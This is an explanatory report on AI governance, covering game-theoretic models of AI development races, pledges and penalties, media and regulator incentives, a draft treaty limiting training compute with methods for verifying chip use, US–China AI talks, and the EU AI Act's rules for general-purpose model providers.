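Several of these simulations build on a model that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) set out in *To regulate or not*. Two teams race to be the first to dominate some field with AI. In each round, a team plays either SAFE, which means paying for precautions, or UNSAFE, which means skipping them. The table gives the model's parameters, with the values from one of the paper's examples:

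| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Rounds a safe team needs to finish | 100 |
| B | Prize for finishing first, shared in a tie | 10,000 |
| b | Total income from AI products in each round, which the teams share according to speed | 4 |
| c | Cost of precautions in each round | 1 |
| s | Speed of an unsafe team (a safe team's speed is 1) | 1.5 |
| f | Chance in each round that an unsafe team is caught and earns nothing from its products | 0.5 |
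| r | Chance that a team that always plays UNSAFE has a disaster and loses all its winnings | 0.6 |

Each team always plays SAFE, always plays UNSAFE, or starts with SAFE and then copies its rival's last move. A team that always plays UNSAFE finishes in W/s rounds, about 67 here. A team that plays UNSAFE only half the time runs half the risk of disaster.

Strategies spread by imitation in a population of 100 teams. From time to time a team compares its average payoff with that of another team, and copies the other's strategy with probability

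1 / (1 + e^(−β(other's payoff − own payoff)))

Here β sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice. If β is 0.1, a team has a 50% chance of copying an equally successful team and a 73% chance of copying one that earns 10 points more. Occasionally, a team tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculate how much time the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

With the values in the table, a team's average payoff per round works out as follows:

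| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team safe | 51.0 | 1.8 |
| Team unsafe | 60.5 | 30.6 |

Two safe teams each get half the prize, which is 50 points per round, plus 2 from products, minus 1 for precautions, for a total of 51. An unsafe team facing a safe one wins the whole prize in 67 rounds, which is worth 150 points per round, plus 1.2 from products. But it has only a 40% chance of keeping these gains, so its expected payoff is 60.5. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The UNSAFE strategy spreads through the population, and everyone ends up with 30.6 instead of 51.

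The chance of getting caught hardly matters in this example. Even if an unsafe team were caught in every round, it would still average 60 against a safe rival, because it would lose only its product income and keep its chance at the prize. To deter teams in a short race, a penalty has to put the prize at risk.

### When a rule helps and when it does harm

When the prize is far larger than the income from products, two simple conditions describe the outcome. Two unsafe teams finish *s* times sooner than two safe ones, but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *r*. Safe play is therefore better for both when *s*(1 − *r*) is below 1, or

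*r* > 1 − 1/*s*

Whether safe play spreads is a different matter. Count half the prize per round as 1 point. A safe team then gets 1 against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe team gets 2*s*(1 − *r*) and *s*(1 − *r*). In a large population, the strategy with the higher total tends to take over, so safe play spreads when 1 is greater than 3*s*(1 − *r*), or

*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

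If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, disaster is so likely that teams learn to be safe without any rule. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe play spreads although every team would score higher if all played safe, so a rule can help. Below 33%, unsafe play spreads and gives every team a higher score. At a risk of 20%, two unsafe teams average about 61 points each and two safe ones 51, so a rule that enforced safe play would lower each team's average by about 10 points.

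Between about 67% and 78%, the game is an assurance game, but unsafe play still spreads because a safe team that meets an unsafe one loses the entire prize.

The claim that a rule can do harm rests on payoffs that include only the teams' own gains and losses. When Han and colleagues shared the losses from a disaster among the racers, the thresholds for a short race stayed the same. But an AI disaster could also hurt people outside the race. Suppose outsiders lost ten times a team's share of the prize. Safe play would then be better overall at any risk above about 3%, instead of 33%. For disasters on that scale, the range of risks in which a rule does harm nearly disappears.

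Unsafe play also spreads as more teams join, even when risk is very high, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one reckless team that wins.

In a very long race, teams can end up playing safer than is best for them. If the prize is a million rounds away, most of their earnings come from products, so getting caught is a serious loss. With a 10% risk of disaster and a 50% chance of getting caught in each round, two unsafe teams average about 1.4 points, compared with about 1.0 for two safe teams. Safe play still spreads, because an unsafe team often loses its customers to a safe rival. Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would leave the teams better off in this case. A developer that expects to reach superintelligence within a few years faces something closer to the short race.

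All these values are assumptions, because there are no data to estimate them from. The thresholds help show which factors matter, but 33% is not an estimate for real AI. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, points out that most models also assume the winner takes the whole prize, although AI development need not follow that pattern. Learning by imitation also requires many races, but a race to superintelligence might happen only once and involve only a handful of developers.

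A "team" in the model can be a company, a country or a region, and the model has no step in which a government applies a treaty to its own companies. This makes it hard to use the model to compare treaties with domestic laws.

### Penalties, rewards and pledges

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe teams punish unsafe rivals or reward safe ones. The punishments and rewards change a team's speed, not its money. A punished team slows down in the next round, and the team that punishes it also loses some speed. Real punishments might include reporting a rival to the authorities or refusing to work with it.

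If the punishment is severe enough to stop both teams, safe play wins throughout the range where it is better for everyone. But punishment can also suppress unsafe play at low levels of risk, where the teams would have gained from it. The researchers call this over-regulation.

Punishment by an outside institution has the same problem. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their stricter version, the penalty cuts an unsafe team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so a safe team overtakes it. That resembles a forced pause in development more than a fine. It greatly reduces unsafe play where a rule is needed, but also where unsafe play leaves everyone better off. A milder penalty, which only removes the unsafe team's speed advantage, causes less over-regulation but also does less good. A regulator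 that knew the risk could use the penalty only where it helps. However, the risks of a new technology often become clear only once it is in wide use, when it may be too late to control it.

Rewards avoid some of this difficulty. A safe team can speed up another safe team by sharing knowledge or staff, though this slows its own work somewhat. Han and colleagues found that in several scenarios such rewards kept development safe and made it faster, without over-regulation. But direct competitors may be reluctant to help each other, so a government might have to provide the reward.

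The 2021 paper mainly proposes a voluntary pledge with a penalty for breaking it. Before the race, each team can offer to play SAFE in every round, and the pledge takes effect only if both teams offer. If a team then breaks the pledge by playing UNSAFE, its rival or an outside institution punishes it. A team that declines to pledge can play UNSAFE without punishment, but a rival that was willing to pledge also plays UNSAFE against it, so a team cannot benefit from its rival's restraint by refusing to pledge.

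The earlier figures show why this avoids over-regulation. At a 60% risk of disaster, a team that declines averages about 31 points, because both teams then go fast. If both pledge and keep their word, each gets 51, minus a small deduction for arranging the pledge. Teams therefore want to pledge, and the penalty only has to stop them from cheating to get 60.5. At a 20% risk, declining is worth about 61 points and pledging 51, so teams decline and aren't punished for it. The regulator doesn't need to know the risk, because the teams' choices depend on it.

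Han (2022) compares the policies across speeds and risks in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*. Punishing all unsafe play reduces it even at low risk, whereas punishing only broken pledges reduces it mainly where safe play is better for everyone. The punishment also has to be effective, since some teams in the 2021 simulations pledged falsely when it slowed the punisher as much as the team that broke its pledge.

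This is good evidence for pledges only if teams know the risk and bear most of it themselves. A team that believes the risk is 20% when it is really 60% will decline to pledge, which the system allows. That freedom is harder to defend if a disaster would kill people outside the race. These pledges are also much stricter than ordinary industry promises, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care scheme. Han and colleagues describe them as closer to law than to a voluntary code, since a team that signs accepts a real penalty for breaking its word.

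### Why a larger fine can keep developers out

In the pledge model, only developers that break their pledge are punished. Real inspectors make mistakes, so even a developer that intends to comply risks an undeserved fine. Raising the fine therefore discourages developers from making the pledge as well as from breaking it.

Suppose joining an agreement is worth M to a developer after the cost of obeying it, perhaps because other members also hold back. Cheating would gain the developer G. A cheat pays a fine F with probability *d*, and an honest member pays it by mistake with probability *e*. Obeying is better than cheating when

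(*d* − *e*)F > G

and joining is better than staying out when

M > *e*F

The fine therefore has to be above G/(*d* − *e*) and below M/*e*. If G is $0.5 billion, M is $0.3 billion, *d* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.1 (all invented figures), any fine between $1.25 billion and $3 billion works. If inspectors catch only 20% of cheats, the fine has to be above $5 billion to deter cheating but below $3 billion to attract members, so inspections have to improve before any fine can do both. If inspectors still catch 50% of cheats but the rate of mistaken fines is halved, the range widens to between about $1.1 billion and $6 billion.

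M probably grows as more developers join, since each member then benefits from more restraint by others. An agreement with few members may have to start with small fines and raise them later. This constraint applies mostly to treaties and pledges, because states and companies can refuse to join them. A company can escape a domestic law only by leaving the country or no longer selling there.

### When weak rules make AI less safe

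The race models treat each AI system as the work of one team. In practice, one company often builds a general-purpose model and others adapt it for hospitals, law firms or banks. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask which of these companies a safety rule should cover. In their model, the general-purpose developer first invests in performance and safety. A specialist company then invests further in both and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. A rule sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

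This simplified version uses invented numbers and leaves out performance. Each unit of safety brings each company 10 points of revenue, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*² points. Without a rule, each company adds 5 units, so the product has 10 units of safety and each company earns 100 − 25 = 75 points.

If a law requires the specialist to sell a product with at least 9 units of safety, the general developer can add nothing, knowing that the specialist must supply all 9. Safety falls from 10 to 9. The general developer's profit rises from 75 to 90, while the specialist's falls from 75 to 9. Before the law, the general developer had a reason to invest because the specialist would not have made up the difference.

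Laufer and colleagues prove that this can happen across a broad class of such games, but only when the required level is no higher than what the companies would have reached without a rule. It also can happen only if the rule covers the specialist, with or without the general developer.

Stronger rules on both companies can leave everyone better off. In the simplified version, if the rules require the general developer to reach 10 units and the finished product to have 20, each company adds 10 units and earns 200 − 100 = 100, compared with 75 before. Each would have liked to invest more if it were sure the other would too, and the rule provides that assurance.

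These results assume that a regulator can measure safety on a single scale and reliably punish anyone who falls short. They also assume that a specialist builds on the general developer's safety work, although adapting a model can sometimes undo its safeguards. Still, it seems right that a rule covering only the companies that use a model may let its developer do less safety work.

### Customers and journalists

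Reputation has played little part in these simulations so far, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticizes existing models for leaving out the social setting of AI development. Some recent models do include customers, regulators and journalists.

In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) model self-interested users, developers and regulators. Regulators earn money when people use AI, for instance through taxes, but enforcement costs them money. If users adopt AI regardless of how well regulators perform, a regulator always does better by not enforcing the rules. The size of the penalty for developers then makes no difference, because nobody imposes it.

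Paying regulators a bonus for catching unsafe developers helps only partly. Once developers comply, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they stop checking and unsafe development returns. A more stable solution is for users to adopt AI only when its regulator has a good record, because regulators then have to enforce the rules to earn anything. In the simulations, this worked when a regulator earned 4 points from adoption and enforcement cost 0.5 points, but failed when enforcement cost 5.

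*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators to the simulation, because users need some way to learn which developers or regulators are doing a good job. If the commentators report accurately on developers, users can avoid unsafe products, and developers become safe even without effective regulators. Regulation remains necessary if the commentators report on regulators instead.

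But when all users follow their advice, commentators gain from investigating only if the chance of being wrong without it, multiplied by the difference in reputation between being right and being wrong, exceeds the cost of investigating. If that chance is 50% and the cost is 5 points, the difference in reputation has to be more than 10 points. The researchers also had the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the four roles, and the models playing commentators investigated more when accuracy brought a larger reward. This is weak evidence about real journalists, because the researchers gave the models every payoff in the instructions.

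Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) remove the regulator entirely in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* Users can pay for a careful news source, which judges a developer correctly with probability *q*, or follow a free one that is right only half the time. From their payoffs, a developer does better by being safe when

*g*(2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*

where *g* is the share of users who follow the careful source, *b* is what the developer earns when a user adopts its product, and *c* is the cost of safety. Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 4. If everyone follows the careful source, it has to be right more than 70% of the time. If only half do, it has to be right more than 90% of the time.

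This kind of pressure can also weaken when it succeeds. Once nearly all products are safe, a user gains little by paying for careful reporting and does better by trusting everyone. As readers leave, *g* falls, and unsafe products can become profitable again.

Some failures are easy to expose. In 2024, for example, Google's AI search feature suggested putting glue on pizza. The answer spread widely online, and Google improved the feature. Anyone could see that the answer was wrong, but a reporter would find it much harder to learn whether a company had skipped tests on a model it uses only internally.

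Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out much of the race between developers, as well as companies' ability to move to countries with lighter rules. The race could make a large difference, because in the short race that Han and colleagues describe, a developer that loses all its customers in every round still has good reason to play UNSAFE. The prize is worth far more than current sales. Bad publicity would deter such a developer only if it also took away something the developer needs to win, such as investors, researchers or computing hardware.

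## Treaties on advanced AI: what exists, what is drafted and how it could be checked

No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build. The first binding treaty on AI is a human rights convention that has not yet taken effect. Researchers have drafted far stricter agreements. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks. Whether a strict treaty could work depends largely on whether each side can check how the other uses its computer chips.

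### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. The EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States and Japan, helped negotiate it, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. States that join must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to use. They must also manage the systems' risks and offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system violates. The convention has no compute threshold (an amount of computation above which a rule applies), and it gives nobody the power to stop a company from training a model.

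These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each state chooses whether to apply them to other companies or to take "other appropriate measures" instead. The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists three choices so far. Norway will apply the duties, the EU will do so through its existing AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for other measures. The term "other appropriate measures" is so vague that a state could join while requiring almost nothing new of its AI developers.

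Article 3 of the convention lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as these comply with international law, and it excludes national defence. It also exempts most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The convention would therefore largely not apply to a government racing to build military AI or a company training a model it has not released.

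Members must report on what they have done and settle disputes by negotiation, but nobody can fine a member for breaking the rules. Hoffman and colleagues found that oversight of this kind made no measurable difference in other treaties.

The convention takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. By October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed, but only the EU had ratified. The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so at least four more parties must ratify, including at least three members. The United States signed in September 2024, but China has not signed. More than two years after its adoption, the convention binds no developer. Companies in the EU already have to obey the AI Act.

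### A draft ban on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a far more ambitious draft. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. Their draft would halt progress toward superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which the team thinks could take decades.

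The draft limits how much computation may go into training a new model, counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |

The upper limit is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that much compute to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about five times as much for gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using models like these, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, reports a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models.

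Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. This rule supports the training limits by slowing down unmonitored training. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly half an H100's top speed in low-precision arithmetic, 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

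Governments would begin by registering existing chips and moving large groups of them into monitored facilities. To find undeclared chips, they would use sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections. They would track new chips from the factory onward. Inspectors would have constant physical access to the monitored chips until more automatic checks were ready.

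The draft also bans some research, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview many of them. Inspectors would check that any permitted training used only approved methods.

A council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would respond to a violator, or to an outsider trying to build superintelligence, with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then disrupt the project by other means. These measures go well beyond the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, which cost outsiders some business but did not threaten their factories.

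Superintelligence could be worth so much to whoever controls it that no sanction would outweigh the gain from breaking the treaty. The draft therefore relies more on making a breach fail than on deterring it. Other countries would first withhold chips and then stop the project before it is finished, which only works if they notice the breach in time.

### The case for the draft, and the objections

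Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer somewhere else might catch up within a couple of years. An American law can't stop a developer in China, and bad press in America is unlikely to. If superintelligence would endanger everyone no matter where it is built, a rule that leaves out even one country able to build it only delays the danger.

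This is a good argument for a treaty, but it depends on the premise that superintelligence is achievable and too dangerous to build. People who worry mainly about misuse or ordinary accidents could get much of what they want from domestic rules. Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the United States could control frontier AI for a time through its own law, without a treaty, if export controls preserved its lead and developers protected their models from theft. But if the lead is only six months, as the later MIRI paper suggests, that time would be short.

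The most obvious objection is that neither government wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues concede this, but think leaders would change their minds if they understood the risk. They propose starting with less demanding steps that build confidence and make each side's work more visible. A crisis might also hasten agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Cuban Missile Crisis led to fairly quick cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. A serious AI accident could have a similar effect, although it could also convince each government that it must get ahead of the other.

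A more technical problem is that, on past trends, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²³ in two years and 4 × 10²¹ in five, which is below the draft's threshold for any monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the need by a factor of about seven. The research ban is meant to slow this decline, but it is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce because people can develop new ideas without a data centre.

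Critics also worry about the power the agreement would give its enforcers. Two governments would decide what the rest of the world may build, while their officials monitored data centres and kept track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrowly limiting the officials' authority and making their work transparent. Their reply is somewhat persuasive if superintelligence is close. But they compare the treaty with the worst alternative and don't show that these safeguards would hold in a country without independent courts or a free press.

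It is also unclear who would enforce the treaty against the United States or China. Neither is likely to use force against the other, because both have nuclear weapons. The injured side's main threat would be to restart its own AI programme, so each government's restraint would depend on how much it gains from the other's restraint (V in the compliance condition). Scher and colleagues chose to leave existing chips in place, so a government could expel the inspectors and immediately start training in its own data centres. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but people would lose many of the benefits of existing AI.

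### Finding the chips

Tracking new chips looks manageable because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs, and three companies make the memory the chips require. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could monitor this supply chain today and could halt production if tracking failed.

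Finding existing chips is harder. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the facilities housing only about 15% of the total. Most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

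Satellites can help find large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One program that searches satellite images recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. These estimates rest mainly on one public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a government that tried to hide a site might succeed even with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

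Whether a hidden site matters depends on the treaty's threshold. The next table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach three limits on training, again assuming 10¹⁵ useful operations per chip per second. MIRI's draft uses the lowest limit, and other proposals use the higher two.

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 300 years |
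| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 months |

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be fairly easy to police, because the only sites that could exceed it within a few months are very hard to hide. But it would permit training runs up to 1,000 times larger than the MIRI draft allows. Someone with a container of chips could exceed the draft's limit in four months. One such breach would not necessarily be a disaster, because the resulting model would be trained with less computation than DeepSeek used for R1. The lower limit gives inspectors a margin for error, but it also restricts far more harmless work.

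The margin would shrink over time. If compute needs keep falling by a factor of three each year, a project that requires 10,000 chips today will require only 100 in a little over four years. Faster chips and methods for spreading training across many small sites would shrink the margin faster. A treaty that relies on counting chips may therefore work well for only a few years, unless it also slows research.

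### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can count its chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed the visits. In future, chips might prove their location remotely by answering messages from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies to a server within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres from it. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could reply from a different machine.

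Knowing what the chips compute is harder. One approach, compute accounting, is like a financial audit. The data centre keeps a record of every job, inspectors verify the record, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a banned training run.

The audit has to be very accurate if the limit is low. At the speed assumed above, a data centre with 10,000 chips can perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is 1.3% of that, so an operator could hide a banned run if the audit failed to account for 2% of the computation. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same data centre could not exceed the limit in 90 days even with every chip devoted to a single model.

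To verify the record, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared work and compare the results. If 2% of the pieces were false, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 200 would have a 98% chance. The inspectors would also have to recognize a false piece, which could be hard because operators might design code and data to pass the test, and AI systems don't always give exactly the same output twice. To keep either government from stealing the other's secrets, the two would also need to repeat the work in a data centre that both trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

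Inspectors could also make a banned training run impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Chips training a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, much more than they need to answer users' questions. If a data centre divided its chips into groups of 128 with only slow connections between the groups, it could still serve users but could not easily train a large model. Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing any code.

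A more advanced proposal, FlexHEG, would attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work or control which other chips it connects to. The processor's casing could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

The methods differ a good deal in how close they are to being usable:

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Usable now, if governments grant access |
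| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Largely usable now, but of uncertain reliability |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Likely to need only minor changes to existing technology |
| FlexHEG | Less than two years to design and test one version, then installation |
| Repeating declared work in a trusted data centre | Needs years of research and new facilities |
| Location checks and monitoring built into chips | Needs years of research and more secure chips |

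Scher and Thiergart made these rough time estimates in November 2024. The two years for FlexHEG is how long the work would take, and doesn't mean that such devices exist now. Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper, give no date. They think people could probably get around the technical checks until research has made substantial progress. But they expect that states could eventually combine six largely separate kinds of evidence, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

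Stronger checks also bring new dangers. Inspectors might steal valuable models, and governments might be tempted to misuse devices that can switch off a rival's chips. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of these devices.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have discussed AI risks since 2023. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, American officials raised the possibility of losing control of AI, but the Chinese delegation treated this as a theoretical concern and turned to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments still agreed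 later in 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in more talks until spring 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. The White House published its account of the results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's passage on AI beside a nearly identical one from China's State Council. Both passages announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by or in November, and an agreement to set up "a bilateral communication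 channel" for incidents. The American passage uses "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

These passages do not require either country to limit, test or report on any model, and they mention no penalty. The agreement is political and has none of the binding duties of a treaty. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would call for its use or what information the two sides would share. A government could therefore keep quiet about an accident without breaking a specific promise.

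The follow-up in November added intentions but no rules. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a speech in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. The alert channel between them was still in development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

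Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safety measures but does not list any. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. The American broadcaster VOA found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks.

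Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development. After the September meeting, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen he rejected any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence. China's position is less blunt. The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for joint work on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. But he offered no limit on Chinese development. Baker and colleagues say China has retreated from stricter safety proposals, amid arguments that failing to develop AI would be the greatest threat to the country's security.

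The two governments also remain rivals over hardware. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected.

An incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent from an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a prompt warning could help show that the break-in was not deliberate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff.

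The arrangement covers the two most important countries, and their leaders agreed on it about four months after officials began exploring it. It has no enforcement and concerns accidents rather than the pace of development. In an assurance game, better information about a rival can be enough to make care the best choice. Regular contact may therefore help a little if both governments already prefer shared restraint, but Trump's statements suggest that he does not.

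### Should a treaty come first?

Scher and colleagues give good reasons not to delay a treaty. Each year more chips spread around the world, and better methods reduce the number needed for a dangerous project. Large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet, they think, but could appear once governments see more military value in AI. And if a developer trains a model that can do much of the work of AI research, limits on training will no longer be enough. A treaty would then also have to control how people use existing models, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

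A treaty signed soon would depend on systems that governments have not built: a shared register of chips, a trained corps of inspectors, and workload-checking equipment that both sides trust. Domestic law could supply some of these sooner, and many of the same verification methods work within one country. A government that had already inspected its own companies could also make a rival a more credible offer.

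Starting with strict domestic rules may hold a country back, which is the problem a treaty is supposed to solve. Baker and colleagues observe that lawmakers in the United States and China seem to have backed away from ambitious rules for fear of falling behind. The risk depends on the rule. Registering chips and reporting incidents take a developer little time, so a country can require them whatever its rivals do. A cap on training could make a country lose its lead, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept one without reliable evidence that the other has done the same.

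## The European Union's AI Act and the makers of general-purpose models

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter covers the companies that make general-purpose AI models. This is the Act's term for models that can be used for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can inspect and fine these companies, whereas no outside authority could do so under the chemical industry's Responsible Care code. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. Four months later it had sent questions to many of the companies but fined none.

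### What the Act requires

The duties fall on "providers", which, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, are companies or other bodies that develop a model and place it on the EU market, whether for money or free. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give certain information to regulators and to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training material.

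Providers of the most advanced models have further duties, because the Act regards them as a "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as a risk that stems from a model's most powerful capabilities and could spread widely, harming public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples. A provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

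The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can contest this for its model, and the Commission can add models below the threshold that are similarly capable. The threshold is ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, but crossing it only triggers duties. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are over the draft treaty's limit but below the Act's threshold. The Commission would have to lower the threshold or classify more models individually to keep covering equally capable models as training methods improve.

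This chapter doesn't limit how capable a model may be, and a developer doesn't need a licence to train one. The Act makes it more costly to skip precautions, but a company that takes them can still develop models as fast as it likes.

Amendments delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For now, the makers of general-purpose models have safety duties that many companies adapting those models do not. Regulating the makers of general-purpose models first is the less worrying order in the model by Laufer and colleagues, because weak rules reduced safety there only when they covered the specialist company.

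### The Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify how. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. It has chapters on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have committed under the Code to reassess risks after a serious incident, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

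Makers of general-purpose models must meet the Act's requirements whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. A company that signs can show compliance by following the Code, while one that refuses has to show it some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) adds in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

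The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed these signatories in September 2026:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 13 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

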